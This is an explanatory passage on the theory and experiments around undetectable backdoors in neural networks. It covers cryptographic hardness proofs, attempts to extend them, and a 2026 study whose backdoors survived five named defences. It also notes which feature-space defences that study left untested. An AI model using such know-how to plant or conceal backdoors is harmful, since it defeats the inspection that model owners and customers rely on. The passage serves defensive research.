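Some backdoors may be undetectable by any practical test. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can distinguish certain backdoored networks from clean ones, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer whose features are random instead of learned. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a form of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction that involves only a few of many variables. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee is slightly weaker than cryptographers usually require, because a test's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero, but not fast enough to count as negligible.

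Anyone with the weights can compute the features, so for these networks the proof also rules out every efficient detector that relies on features. It doesn't cover defenses that have access to triggered images at run time, such as FIRE. It also doesn't rule out a repair that the owner applies to every model without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

Researchers have tried to extend the result to other networks. Kalavasis and colleagues give a construction for more general networks that relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful cryptographic tool, but Eggen and colleagues note that it has no practical demonstration. Eggen and colleagues also describe a preprint in which Choudhary and colleagues claim a proof for pretrained image classifiers. That proof requires the network to use the ReLU activation function. It compares the backdoored model with a clean model made by adding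 random noise to the original's weights, so it doesn't show that the backdoored model would be hard to distinguish from the original.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that a defender can't in practice detect their backdoors in a ResNet-18 or a vision transformer. They reduce detection to deciding which of two unknown distributions a model's weights came from, a problem they conjecture is intractable. The conjecture applies to a customer who outsources training and has no clean model for comparison. Someone with the original model could check for a backdoor by comparing the weights.

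Eggen and colleagues tested their backdoors on everyday photographs and biomedical images against five defences: fine-pruning, clipping the weights, adding noise to the weights, and two methods that reconstruct triggers in pixel space, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv. None neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. The five did not include FeatureRE or a repair like Iwahana and colleagues', both of which search for the kind of direction in feature space that the attack exploits.
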